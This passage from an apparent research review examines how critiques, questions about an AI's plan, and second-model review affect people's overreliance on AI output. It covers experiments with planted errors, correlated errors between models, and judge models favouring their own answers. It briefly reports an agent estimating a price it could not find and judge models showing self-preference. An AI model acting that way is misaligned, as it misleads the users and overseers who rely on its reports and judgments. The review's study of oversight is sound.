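All figures except the action counts are medians, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Drosos and colleagues hoped for more varied lists because they worry that AI makes people's work more alike. But picking rows at random would also produce very varied lists, so variety is not a sign of quality.

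Four individual questionnaire items did differ significantly. People with critiques agreed less that they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong (3.1 against 4.1 out of 5, on average). They also agreed less with two statements that the task required them to understand the data or its subject, and agreed more that the system "provides security". The researchers think the critiques may have helped people with an unfamiliar subject, but also see signs of overreliance. The three questionnaires had 42 items, so chance alone would produce about two significant differences, and the four items are weak evidence that critiques make people less watchful. The questionnaires offer no evidence that critiques make people more watchful.

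### What participants did with the critiques

The evidence for the critiques is mostly what participants said as they worked. One participant had assumed that a grant's impact grows in proportion to its size. They first dismissed the critique of this factor as "just a warning", but later said it helped counter their bias. Another realized that their search terms were too narrow. A third found the critique of a film's box office takings confusing and ended up giving that factor less weight. Drosos and colleagues call this "productive confusion".

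An AI suggested ranking films by their Rotten Tomatoes scores, and a critique beside the suggestion warned that critics and audiences may disagree. Two people reacted differently to the critique. One thought that critics know more about the film business and apparently gave the scores more weight. The other wondered how many people had rated the films and gave the scores less weight. Both had thought about the suggestion, but the study cannot show which of them made the better choice.

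Other participants got little from the critiques. One was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and said that a critique that didn't show what was wrong was "just noise". Another complained that some critiques stated the obvious. That participant also lost track of their decisions and worried that they had not weighed the factors properly. Participants compared the critiques with cookie notices and license agreements, which people routinely dismiss. Presenting the critiques as plain warnings avoided the side effects of an AI character, but it may have made the critiques easier to ignore. Drosos and colleagues advise designers not to make critiques look like alerts.

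Critiques would probably get less attention in ordinary use than in the study, where the researchers asked participants to inspect every part of each card, including the critique, and to talk about what they were doing.

### Five conditions that may matter

From the sessions and interviews, the researchers identified five conditions that seemed to affect how people responded:

- Urgency: One participant said that critiques could put people off during a "quick and dirty job" but would be very useful in a large or exploratory project.
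- Importance: Participants saw little risk in choosing a bad film, but some wanted to think more carefully before giving a charity thousands of pounds.
- Expertise: A critique taught one newcomer that young charities may not have had time to build a track record. People who knew a subject were more likely to find that the critiques repeated what they already knew.
- Whether the user can act on the critique: Some critiques suggested a quick edit, such as adding a keyword. Others called for data that the spreadsheet didn't contain, or only gave the user something to think about.
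- Responsibility: Some participants felt most responsible for checking the final list, and others for checking each factor. One liked critiques that used the word "may", because these left the decision to the user.

These conditions are hypotheses. The researchers did not vary urgency or responsibility, and people who described how they would behave under pressure were only predicting. Other research gives some support for importance. *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, mentions a survey-based study suggesting that people review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes.

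Making critiques easier to act on could also defeat their purpose. One participant wanted a button that would carry out the suggested change. Users would probably accept more critiques with such a button, just as developers resolve more code review comments when a ready-made fix is attached. But they could click it without considering whether the critique is right.

### Why the study counted no errors

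The researchers told participants that there was no correct list. The study therefore has no hit rate or false alarm rate, so it can't show whether critiques helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Someone who thinks longer about a sound factor can still reject it for a poor reason.

Drosos and colleagues argue for studying professionals' experience of critiques first, to learn whether and how critiques help them, before comparing different versions. The best wording would not matter if critiques were useless. Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) give two further reasons in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*. They consider critiques the wrong tool for clear errors, which call for software that helps people find and fix mistakes. They also note that the content, timing and placement of critiques probably interact, so it is hard to test one before settling the others.

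This is a good reason to begin with interviews, but a task without a single right answer can still include clearly bad suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided whether to adopt each of eight AI suggestions for improving their own proposals. The researchers designed four to be sound and four to be flawed, so they could count good and bad decisions. A ranking study could likewise include some factors that work against the user's goal and give the good and bad factors equally forceful critiques.

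The sample was also small, with 12 people in each group, so the study had only a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect on the questionnaires. Drosos and colleagues estimate that an 80% chance would have required about 26 per group. The comparison group may have received some provocation too, because two of the suggested charity factors had no data behind them and several participants treated this gap as a prompt to think.

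### When people see critiques every day

Each participant saw the critiques in a single 90-minute session, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It divides a tool's effect on people who have used it repeatedly into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

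Suppose critiques lead first-time users to reject 20 percentage points more of the bad suggestions, but the increase is only 5 points among people who have seen critiques for a month. The immediate effect is 20 points and the habituation effect is −15. Researchers could separate the two by comparing people who have had critiques all month, people who first see them on the last day, and people who never see them.

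Habituation can also be useful. The paper notes that people may follow a tool as often as before but learn to follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. If someone ignores more critiques after a month, a count of ignored critiques would not show whether they had become careless or had learned which ones are worth reading.

The closest evidence from everyday use concerns chatbots that ask questions. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) describes a chatbot meant to help students and junior researchers choose a research direction. Over 223 conversations, most users reverted to expecting direct answers, which the paper attributes to habits from other chatbots. The conversations were anonymous, so they may not show how any one person changed. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) is a short study of a chatbot that prompted 12 graduate students to plan and reflect on their day. It warns that people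 may recognize patterns in a model's questions and lose interest, even if the wording varies.

A system could adjust its critiques to the user instead of criticizing everything. von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, after testing tools for interpreting art and for identifying privacy risks. Experts sometimes found the tools' challenges condescending or redundant, while novices sometimes treated the tools as experts and may have given their suggestions too much weight. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people relied on an AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions when it adapted its explanations to their trust, including by giving reasons against its own advice. Adapting to trust would reduce the number of critiques, but trust does not measure an answer's quality, so someone who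 trusts a reliable AI for good reason would still see objections to correct advice.

### A false sense of diligence

Users who keep reading the critiques may start to count reading them as checking the output. Drosos and colleagues cite a study of a chatbot that helped researchers write about the possible impacts of their work. The chatbot could make their writing more critical, but people could also treat it as their only source of guidance and gain "a false sense of due diligence". The higher "security" ratings in the Microsoft experiment would fit this pattern, although they don't show that anyone checked less.

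In the ranking tool, a user could respond to every critique and still end up with a bad list, because the critiques covered the factors but not the AI's later judgments about which rows met them. If the AI misread a grant application, that charity would get the wrong score even if the factor was sensible and its critique well considered. One participant said they would find it hard not to go back over the whole list, in case they had missed something "the AI didn't ask me".

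## Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show users a plan as well as a result. Agents that write code or edit spreadsheets often have a "plan mode", in which the agent lists its intended steps and waits for approval before changing anything. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which evaluates a plan mode for Excel, explains that this lets users catch wrong assumptions early. A six-step plan also takes less time to read than the report based on it, and one bad step can spoil the whole report.

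But a model also writes the plan, and users may accept it as readily as the result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some participants could edit an agent's plan before the agent acted on it. Not all of them noticed the grammar errors in one plan, and the paper suggests that people may also have overlooked steps that were wrong but convincing.

In a January 2026 study, Ghosh, Sarkar, Lindley and Poelitz tested whether questions about an AI's plan make people review it more carefully. Some participants had to name an assumption behind a step, and others had to say what would happen if a key step changed. People overlooked fewer errors with the assumption questions than with the what-if questions, but the study doesn't settle whether either kind is better than no questions.

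### Five drafts and three planted errors

The 214 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, each did the same five writing tasks. For each task, they clicked a button to see a plan by GPT-4o and a draft based on it. The researchers told the model to put an error in each of three plans, and each error carried over into the draft.

| Task | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Write a library notice about three new services | None |
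| Report to a design team on user reviews of an app | One step emphasizes praise, although many reviews are complaints |
| Write a persuasive essay for allowing imports of prescription drugs | None |
| Summarize a city council meeting for the mayor | No step covers follow-up actions, which the task asks for |
| Summarize a news article on the date of Anne Frank's death for the Anne Frank House | Two needless steps add themes and her diary's symbolic importance |

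Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use, from 1 to 5. Then 45 people answered assumption questions, 50 answered what-if questions, and 59 answered both kinds, with the assumption questions first. The other 60 just clicked "Proceed". The questions were compulsory, like the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it, and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

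The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or, for the two sound outputs, raised no false problem. They reported overreliance on the three flawed outputs separately from underreliance on the two sound ones.

### The two kinds of question

For the app reviews, the flawed instruction was step 5 of the plan. The table shows how each kind of question could apply to it.

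| Kind of question | What participants had to answer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | What assumptions underlie step 5, "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements"? | "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important"; "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive"; or the user's own answer |
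| What-if | Which is the most critical step in the plan? What happens if this step fails or changes? | Any of the six steps, then a few words about the effect, or "No impact" |

Participants given assumption questions could choose which steps to examine. They had to answer questions about at least one step and on average did so for several. Neither kind of question had an official right answer, and participants got no feedback on their choices.

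Fischer and colleagues include assumptions and consequences among their ten question topics, but they ask about the user's assumptions, while these questions are about the AI's. The researchers expected the assumption questions to make people examine the reasons behind a plan, and the what-if questions to make them test it against alternatives.

### What the experiment found

People who answered assumption questions had the lowest overreliance, and people who answered what-if questions had the highest. The difference was significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), and its reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. People who had no questions fell between these two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

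Underreliance was also lowest with assumption questions. It was highest with no questions, but none of the differences was significant. If the pattern is real, assumption questions helped people both reject flawed outputs and accept sound ones, which general wariness can't explain. What-if questions seem, if anything, to have made people more accepting. That is plausible, because explaining why a plan would fail without a step also explains why the step is there.

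Feedback was more accurate with assumption questions than with what-if questions (p = 0.04), and again neither group differed significantly from the group without questions.

People also revised their readiness ratings more often when given assumption questions than when given no questions (p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants. Revision is also a weak measure because it includes changes from a correct rating to a wrong one.

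The unadjusted tests also treat every response as if it came from a different person, although each participant reviewed all five outputs. The main comparison of overreliance uses 285 responses from 95 people. Someone who is careless on one task is often careless on the next, so these tests can make a difference look more certain than it is.

Dropouts may also have skewed the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation and attribute the uneven group sizes to dropouts. If the groups started out equal, the assumption group lost at least a quarter of its members. If the people who left were the less careful ones, that group would look better than it should. However, the group that answered both kinds of question did everything the assumption group did and more, and it still ended up with 59 people, so the questions probably didn't drive people away.

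### An adjusted result that points the other way

In the abstract, the researchers report that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Their appendix, as printed, shows the opposite. It gives a statistical model of feedback accuracy that accounts for repeated responses, differences between tasks, and participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. In this model, adjusted accuracy is 33% with assumption questions and 52% with no questions. The odds of accurate feedback (the chance of accurate feedback divided by the chance of inaccurate feedback) are about 0.49 with assumption questions and 1.08 without, a statistically significant reduction (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

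The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally reversed the coding, so that the model predicted inaccurate feedback. The order of all four groups is the exact reverse of the order in the raw data:

| Group | Accuracy rank in the raw data | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | 1 (highest) | 33% | 67% |
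| Both kinds | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 4 (lowest) | 58% | 42% |

The results by task are reversed as well. In the raw data, people gave less accurate feedback on the three flawed outputs than on the two sound ones, while in the statistical model they appear to do better on the flawed ones. Adjusting for thinking style and experience is unlikely to reverse both patterns. The researchers also say the model's result agrees with the raw data, and at one point they interpret its low figure for assumption questions as a reduction in mistakes, which makes sense only if the model predicts mistakes.

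If the coding is reversed, the odds of accurate feedback were about 2.2 times as high with assumption questions as with none, and the abstract understates the evidence. But two p-values in the appendix conflict whichever way the coding runs. The odds ratio for assumption questions against no questions has a p-value of 0.002, while a follow-up test of the same two groups gives 0.33. The follow-up test corrects for the number of comparisons, but by our calculation that should raise the p-value only to about 0.01, so at least one of these figures seems to be wrong.

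The comparison between the two kinds of question is better supported. Assumption questions did better in the raw data, and they would also do better in the adjusted model if its coding is reversed. The claim that assumption questions are better than no questions needs a corrected analysis, because the raw data show no significant advantage and the adjusted model shows either a clear benefit or a clear harm, depending on how the researchers coded it.

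### Hints in the answer options

Even the advantage over what-if questions may have little to do with thinking about assumptions. GPT-4o wrote the assumption options separately for each step, whereas the what-if questions followed the same template for every task. As a result, some of the options contained hints about the error.

In the app review task, one option for step 5 is that maintaining the team's confidence "is most important", which is more or less a critique of the step. The hint is even clearer in the council summary, where the plan lacks a step on follow-up actions and one option for its last step is "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". Anyone who opened that question saw a mention of the missing topic. The what-if template, by contrast, asks users to pick a critical step from those already in the plan, so it can't direct them to a missing step.

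The experiment therefore compared questions that included specific, model-written content with questions that did not. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people to write down the assumptions without giving them options, or show another group the same options as plain statements.

A product that relied on such hints would need a model that writes revealing options for flawed steps and harmless ones for sound steps. GPT-4o's options were not always reliable. One option for the app review task refers to a 300-word limit, but the task has no such limit and the draft is more than 500 words. In the appendix, three of the assumption questions also quote the wrong step of the plan. One of these was meant to address a needless step in the Anne Frank plan, so if participants saw the question as printed, it directed them away from the error. The researchers say good questions of this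 kind are hard to write and suggest having people or another model check them.

### What felt helpful

In the abstract, the researchers also report that participants found the what-if questions most helpful. The detailed results are less clear. People who answered both kinds of question rated them as significantly more helpful than people who answered only one kind. Among people who answered only one kind, those who got what-if questions gave higher ratings, but the difference was not significant. Each participant had only one version, so no participant compared the versions.

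Still, the helpfulness ratings did not track overreliance. The group that answered both kinds of question gave the highest ratings, but its overreliance did not differ significantly from any other group's. The what-if group had the highest overreliance, yet it rated its questions at least as highly as the assumption group did. The high ratings for the pair are therefore not evidence that the second question added anything.

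Ghosh and colleagues suggest that two sets of questions may divide people's attention too much. People did rate the two sets together as more mentally demanding than the assumption questions alone, although overall workload did not differ significantly between groups. The extra what-if question may instead have restored some confidence in a plan that people had just begun to doubt. It may also be that the assumption questions never helped much. People in the combined group answered the same assumption questions and saw the same hints, so a strong effect should have appeared there too. A trial with the order reversed, or with two assumption questions in place of one of each kind, would help distinguish these explanations.

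### What the interviews add

The researchers also watched 12 other people do three of the tasks while thinking aloud. Only four read the plan first. Five focused mainly on the draft, and three consulted the plan when they needed it. With either kind of question, people often examined steps they had skipped and went back to the source material. This is probably the best argument for making such questions compulsory, because reviewers don't benefit from a plan they haven't read.

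One participant skimmed the draft about the app reviews and didn't know how to start checking it. When an assumption question led them back to a particular step, they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the reviews. Another realized that a plan favored one group's point of view, although the task had not asked for that. One participant who preferred the what-if questions said that imagining a central step failing showed how much the rest of the plan depended on it.

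Six of the 12 participants liked the assumption questions best, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred no questions. Seven rated the version with no questions least useful, three chose the assumption questions, and one chose the what-if questions. Complaints about the assumption questions came mostly from people who thought the AI's reasoning was already clear. One participant found that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

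The interviews can't show which questions catch more errors. Participants reviewed the same two outputs, one flawed and one sound, under each of the three conditions, so by the second round they had already had a chance to find the error. The interviews do show how a question can lead to a specific objection, but participants could call an assumption question useful whether or not it led them to the planted error.

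### Reviewing the plan or the finished work

Participants saw the plan and the finished draft together before they answered any questions. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main benefit claimed for plan mode, that users can stop a mistake before the agent acts on it. It also had no group that answered questions about the draft, so it can't show whether asking about the plan works better than asking about the draft.

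The researchers deliberately excluded errors that arise when an AI carries out a sound plan, but they seem to have included one by accident. The plan for the council summary sensibly includes a step to record the decision and the vote. The draft for the mayor states that the motion passed unanimously, while the minutes record only that it carried. No question about the plan's assumptions would reveal this. A participant who noticed the invented detail but not the missing action items would also probably have counted as missing the error.

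The gap between plan and result can be much wider with agents that search the web or use other software. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. A plan to look up the prices and compare the totals would have been correct.

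A sensible plan can even make such errors harder to catch. In a second study, participants reviewed finished tasks and often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks and there were only 12 participants, so the gap may not be due to the displays.

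The third study more closely tests showing people assumptions directly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the requirements and assumptions, and another 12 people used it to look for errors. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. This interface stated the assumptions, whereas the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues asked users to identify them. Asking might prevent some of the false confidence, but neither study compared the two approaches.

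The main result of *Waypoint* (2026) is also about confidence. It tested a more structured way to review coding agents' plans. Its plans highlight decisions and include checklists for accepting the work, and users can comment on or reject individual parts. Fifteen of 16 participants said it helped them better understand what the agent would do, and participants felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself (3.88 against 3.38, on average), which is an improvement only if the plan is sound. The paper notes that these answers are not decisions about people's own projects.

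## One model reviewing another inside a product

In the experiments so far, people saw a critique, a question or a second answer and decided what to do with it. A product can also have one model review another's work before the user sees anything. On March 30, 2026, Microsoft announced one feature of each kind for Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a company's files and writes long reports with citations. In Critique, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude revises it before the user gets it. In Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and a summary shows where the reports agree and differ.

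### What the user sees

According to Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Critique's reviewer checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether a precise citation supports each key claim. It then "generates an enhanced report" by rewriting the text, although Microsoft says the reviewer should not become a second author.

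| | Critique | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | GPT drafts, Claude revises | GPT and Claude, separately |
| What the user receives | One finished report | Two full reports and a summary |
| Who settles a disagreement | Claude | The user |

Neither the announcement nor Microsoft's support pages describe any way to see the first draft or the reviewer's objections and changes. A user can select GPT alone and ask the same question again, but this produces a new report, not the draft that Claude revised. So if GPT wrote that a market grew by 12% and Claude changed the figure to 8%, the user sees only 8% and has no reason to think the figure was changed.

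Council users can see such a conflict. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Council keeps both full reports, and a separate "judge" model summarizes where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. Users who read only the summary depend on the judge to identify conflicts, but they can check the summary against the reports.

Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether Critique is the default. According to the announcement, Critique runs whenever the user leaves the model menu on "Auto". Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a notice to administrators, originally matched this, but on April 29 Microsoft changed the notice to say that Critique runs when the user selects "Critique". One undated support page still describes Auto as preselected and as running Critique, while another Microsoft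 page tells users to choose Critique from the menu. The April 29 change suggests that users now have to choose Critique. They have to choose Council in any case.

Both features are previews for organizations in Microsoft's Frontier program, which gives early access to experimental features, and an administrator must first allow Anthropic's models. Microsoft planned a general release of both for July 2026, but in August it moved the date to December (*Critique in Researcher*, 2026; *Researcher Council*, 2026). In late November, its roadmap still listed Critique as in development. Microsoft also expects the workflow to become "bidirectional" (Petri, *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*), which presumably means that GPT would also review Claude's drafts.

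### What the benchmark measures

Microsoft supports Critique with results from a benchmark of 100 research tasks, which *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced. The tasks come from real requests to Perplexity, an AI search company. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, about half of them on factual accuracy and the rest on depth, presentation and citations. A model judges whether the report meets each criterion, and the score is:

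total weight of the criteria met / total of all positive weights

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. For example, suppose a task has three desirable criteria worth 20, 10 and 10 points and one fault worth −10. A report that meets the first two criteria but contains the fault would score (20 + 10 − 10) / 40, or 50%.

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the original paper. Perplexity scored 50.4 with this judge, so the lead is about 13.9%. Petri quotes Microsoft's statement that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher" but doesn't say higher than what. The figure is Researcher's lead over Perplexity, though a reader could easily mistake it for the improvement from adding a reviewer.

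Microsoft's announcement also compares Critique with Researcher running a single model. Critique raised the score for breadth and depth by 3.33, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. If these are points on the same 100-point scale, the review accounts for roughly three points of the seven-point lead, and the rest comes from other parts of Researcher. Microsoft reports no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so the gain might come from the second pass rather than the second model.

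### Better reports and less checking

This benchmark didn't require anyone to find errors in a report, so its scores don't measure how well users check. Users might also check a better report less carefully. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and the user would catch four, leaving six. If the reviewer removes three, but the user trusts the finished report more and catches only one of the remaining seven, six errors are still left. Microsoft would therefore need to measure what users do as well as what the models write.

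Microsoft describes the finished report as "more reliable and easier to trust". Users can reasonably trust the report more if it really is more reliable, but that trust doesn't help them find the errors that remain. Microsoft's own guidance on overreliance describes AI critiques as signals for when users should verify an answer. Critique gives users no such signal, because its objections go only to a model.

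The improvement in presentation could make this worse. In the original DRACO results, the best system scored about 90% on presentation and 68% on factual accuracy. According to a Harvard commentary, AI is best at producing polished, well-structured output, which is also where non-specialists find errors hardest to detect.

There is still a good case for reviewing drafts out of sight. Many users would never read the reviewer's notes, but they benefit from every error Claude removes and don't have to deal with false objections. However, Claude may act on a false objection and replace a correct statement with a wrong one. In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, human reviewers deleted some of the critic's invented bugs, but Critique's users can't do this. AI code reviewers usually leave their comments where developers can reject them.

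### What agreement between two models is worth

Microsoft suggests that seeing "consensus vs. conflict" in Council lets people make high-stakes decisions with greater confidence. Conflict between the models is a reason to check their answers, but consensus justifies less confidence the more often the models make the same mistake.

Suppose two models judge the same 1,000 claims as true or false, and each is wrong about 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 10% of 10%, or ten claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

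share that both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are wrong about exactly the same claims. If both error rates are 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Models disagree | Both right | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
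|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 133 | 833 | 3.9% |
| 0.39 | 45 | 110 | 845 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% |

The two middle rows use error correlations measured in real models. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.26 between open models from different families, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. At 0.26, agreement is still useful, because a verdict both models agree on is wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 10% for a single model's verdict. But that is three times the error rate they would have if their errors were independent. Correlated errors also produce fewer disagreements, so users get fewer reminders to check.

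#### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Reports contain figures and explanations as well as true-or-false claims, so two models can both be wrong without agreeing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

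If the 60% rate applied to the 33 shared failures in the example, the models would appear to agree in 20 and give different wrong answers in the other 13. A Council user would see the conflict in those 13, but might wrongly assume that one of the reports is right.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another good model to catch.

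The most direct evidence on GPT and Claude is a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

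The excess was significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. In one case, the key gives B and all four models chose D. The models are also older than the best ones now available, so the exact rates probably don't apply to Researcher today.

Microsoft's decision to pair models from different companies seems sensible, but it may help less than expected. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another way of reading the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether two models come from different families is a poor predictor of how well they will work together. A more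 accurate reviewer from the same family could be the better choice.

These models judged fixed claims separately, much as Council's models work separately. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text, as in Critique. But a reviewer that opened the cited sources could catch mistakes it would have made from memory. Microsoft doesn't say whether Claude opens them.

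#### Whether more models would help

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with this formula:

number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and two models to about 1.4. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with around 30% for individual models. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

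A vote can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The result depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all models failed together on about 5% of mathematics problems but on none of 130 science questions.

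This supports Council's choice to keep both reports. If one model is right and the other wrong, a user who looks up the disputed point can find the right answer, whereas a merged report might have dropped it. But comparing the reports can't reveal an error they share, so users also need to check some of the points on which the models agree.

### When the judge has a favorite

Models that judge other models' work may favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers more favorably than outside judges did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers barely helped, while showing them reduced the bias by about 8%. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken the bias.

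A model that prefers its own answers isn't always biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's every time, and that earlier studies often failed to separate this from favoritism. The medical study tries to separate the two by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Shared mistakes could still explain part of the gap, because a model that gets a fact wrong will tend to mark the same error as correct in any answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company.

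Critique avoids the most obvious form of the problem because Claude doesn't review its own draft. But Claude also rewrites the report, and Microsoft describes no further review, so only Claude checks what it adds.

The risk in Council is that the judge model's summary may favor one report. Microsoft hasn't named the judge in its announcement, but if it is a GPT or Claude model, it might present the report from its own company's model as more insightful, or miss an error in that report because it would make the same one. Microsoft could reduce this risk by using a judge from a third company, or test for it by having two different judges summarize the same pair of reports.

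Self-preference could also have affected Microsoft's benchmark result, since GPT-5.2 judged reports drafted by GPT against reports from a Perplexity system based on Claude. Detailed criteria may not prevent this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal et al., 2026) for evidence that the bias persists even when the criteria are fully objective.

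The published DRACO scores hint at such a bias. Claude Opus 4.6 led Google's Gemini Deep Research by 8.7 points with a Claude judge, 4.9 with GPT-5.2 and 0.8 with a Gemini judge. The judges use different parts of the scale, so these differences don't prove bias. Microsoft chose GPT-5.2 because it was the strictest of the three, but a strict judge can still be biased. Results from the other two judges would show whether Researcher's lead depends on the choice of judge.

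### What users do with several answers

A search found no user studies of Critique, Council, or other products that show several models' answers or a reviewer's notes on a report. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which people often take agreement as a sign of accuracy.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), some participants saw ten answers from one model to the same question and checked the answers against each other. One participant liked having "a little bit more confirmation". But ten answers from one model are weak confirmation. Ding found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of the science questions tested, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

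Agreement between several AI agents can have a similar effect. According to *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their opinions on factual questions sooner and further when most agents agreed from the start than when agreement spread gradually. Gradual agreement could still raise their confidence because it felt like growing evidence, even though the agents added no new information. A Council summary that lists ten points of agreement might have the same effect if both reports rely on the same source.

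Disagreement can make people more careful. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people judged whether reviews were deceptive, and seeing an explanation that argued against the model's prediction reduced their overreliance on it without significantly lowering their accuracy. But users given two long reports may prefer the better-written one or read only the summary.

Microsoft could test this by planting errors in reports and giving users one of four versions: a single model's report, Critique's finished report, the same report with the reviewer's notes, or Council. Some errors should appear in only one of Council's reports and others in both. If Council users caught more of the errors that appeared in one report but fewer of those in both, they would be using disagreement well but trusting agreement too much.
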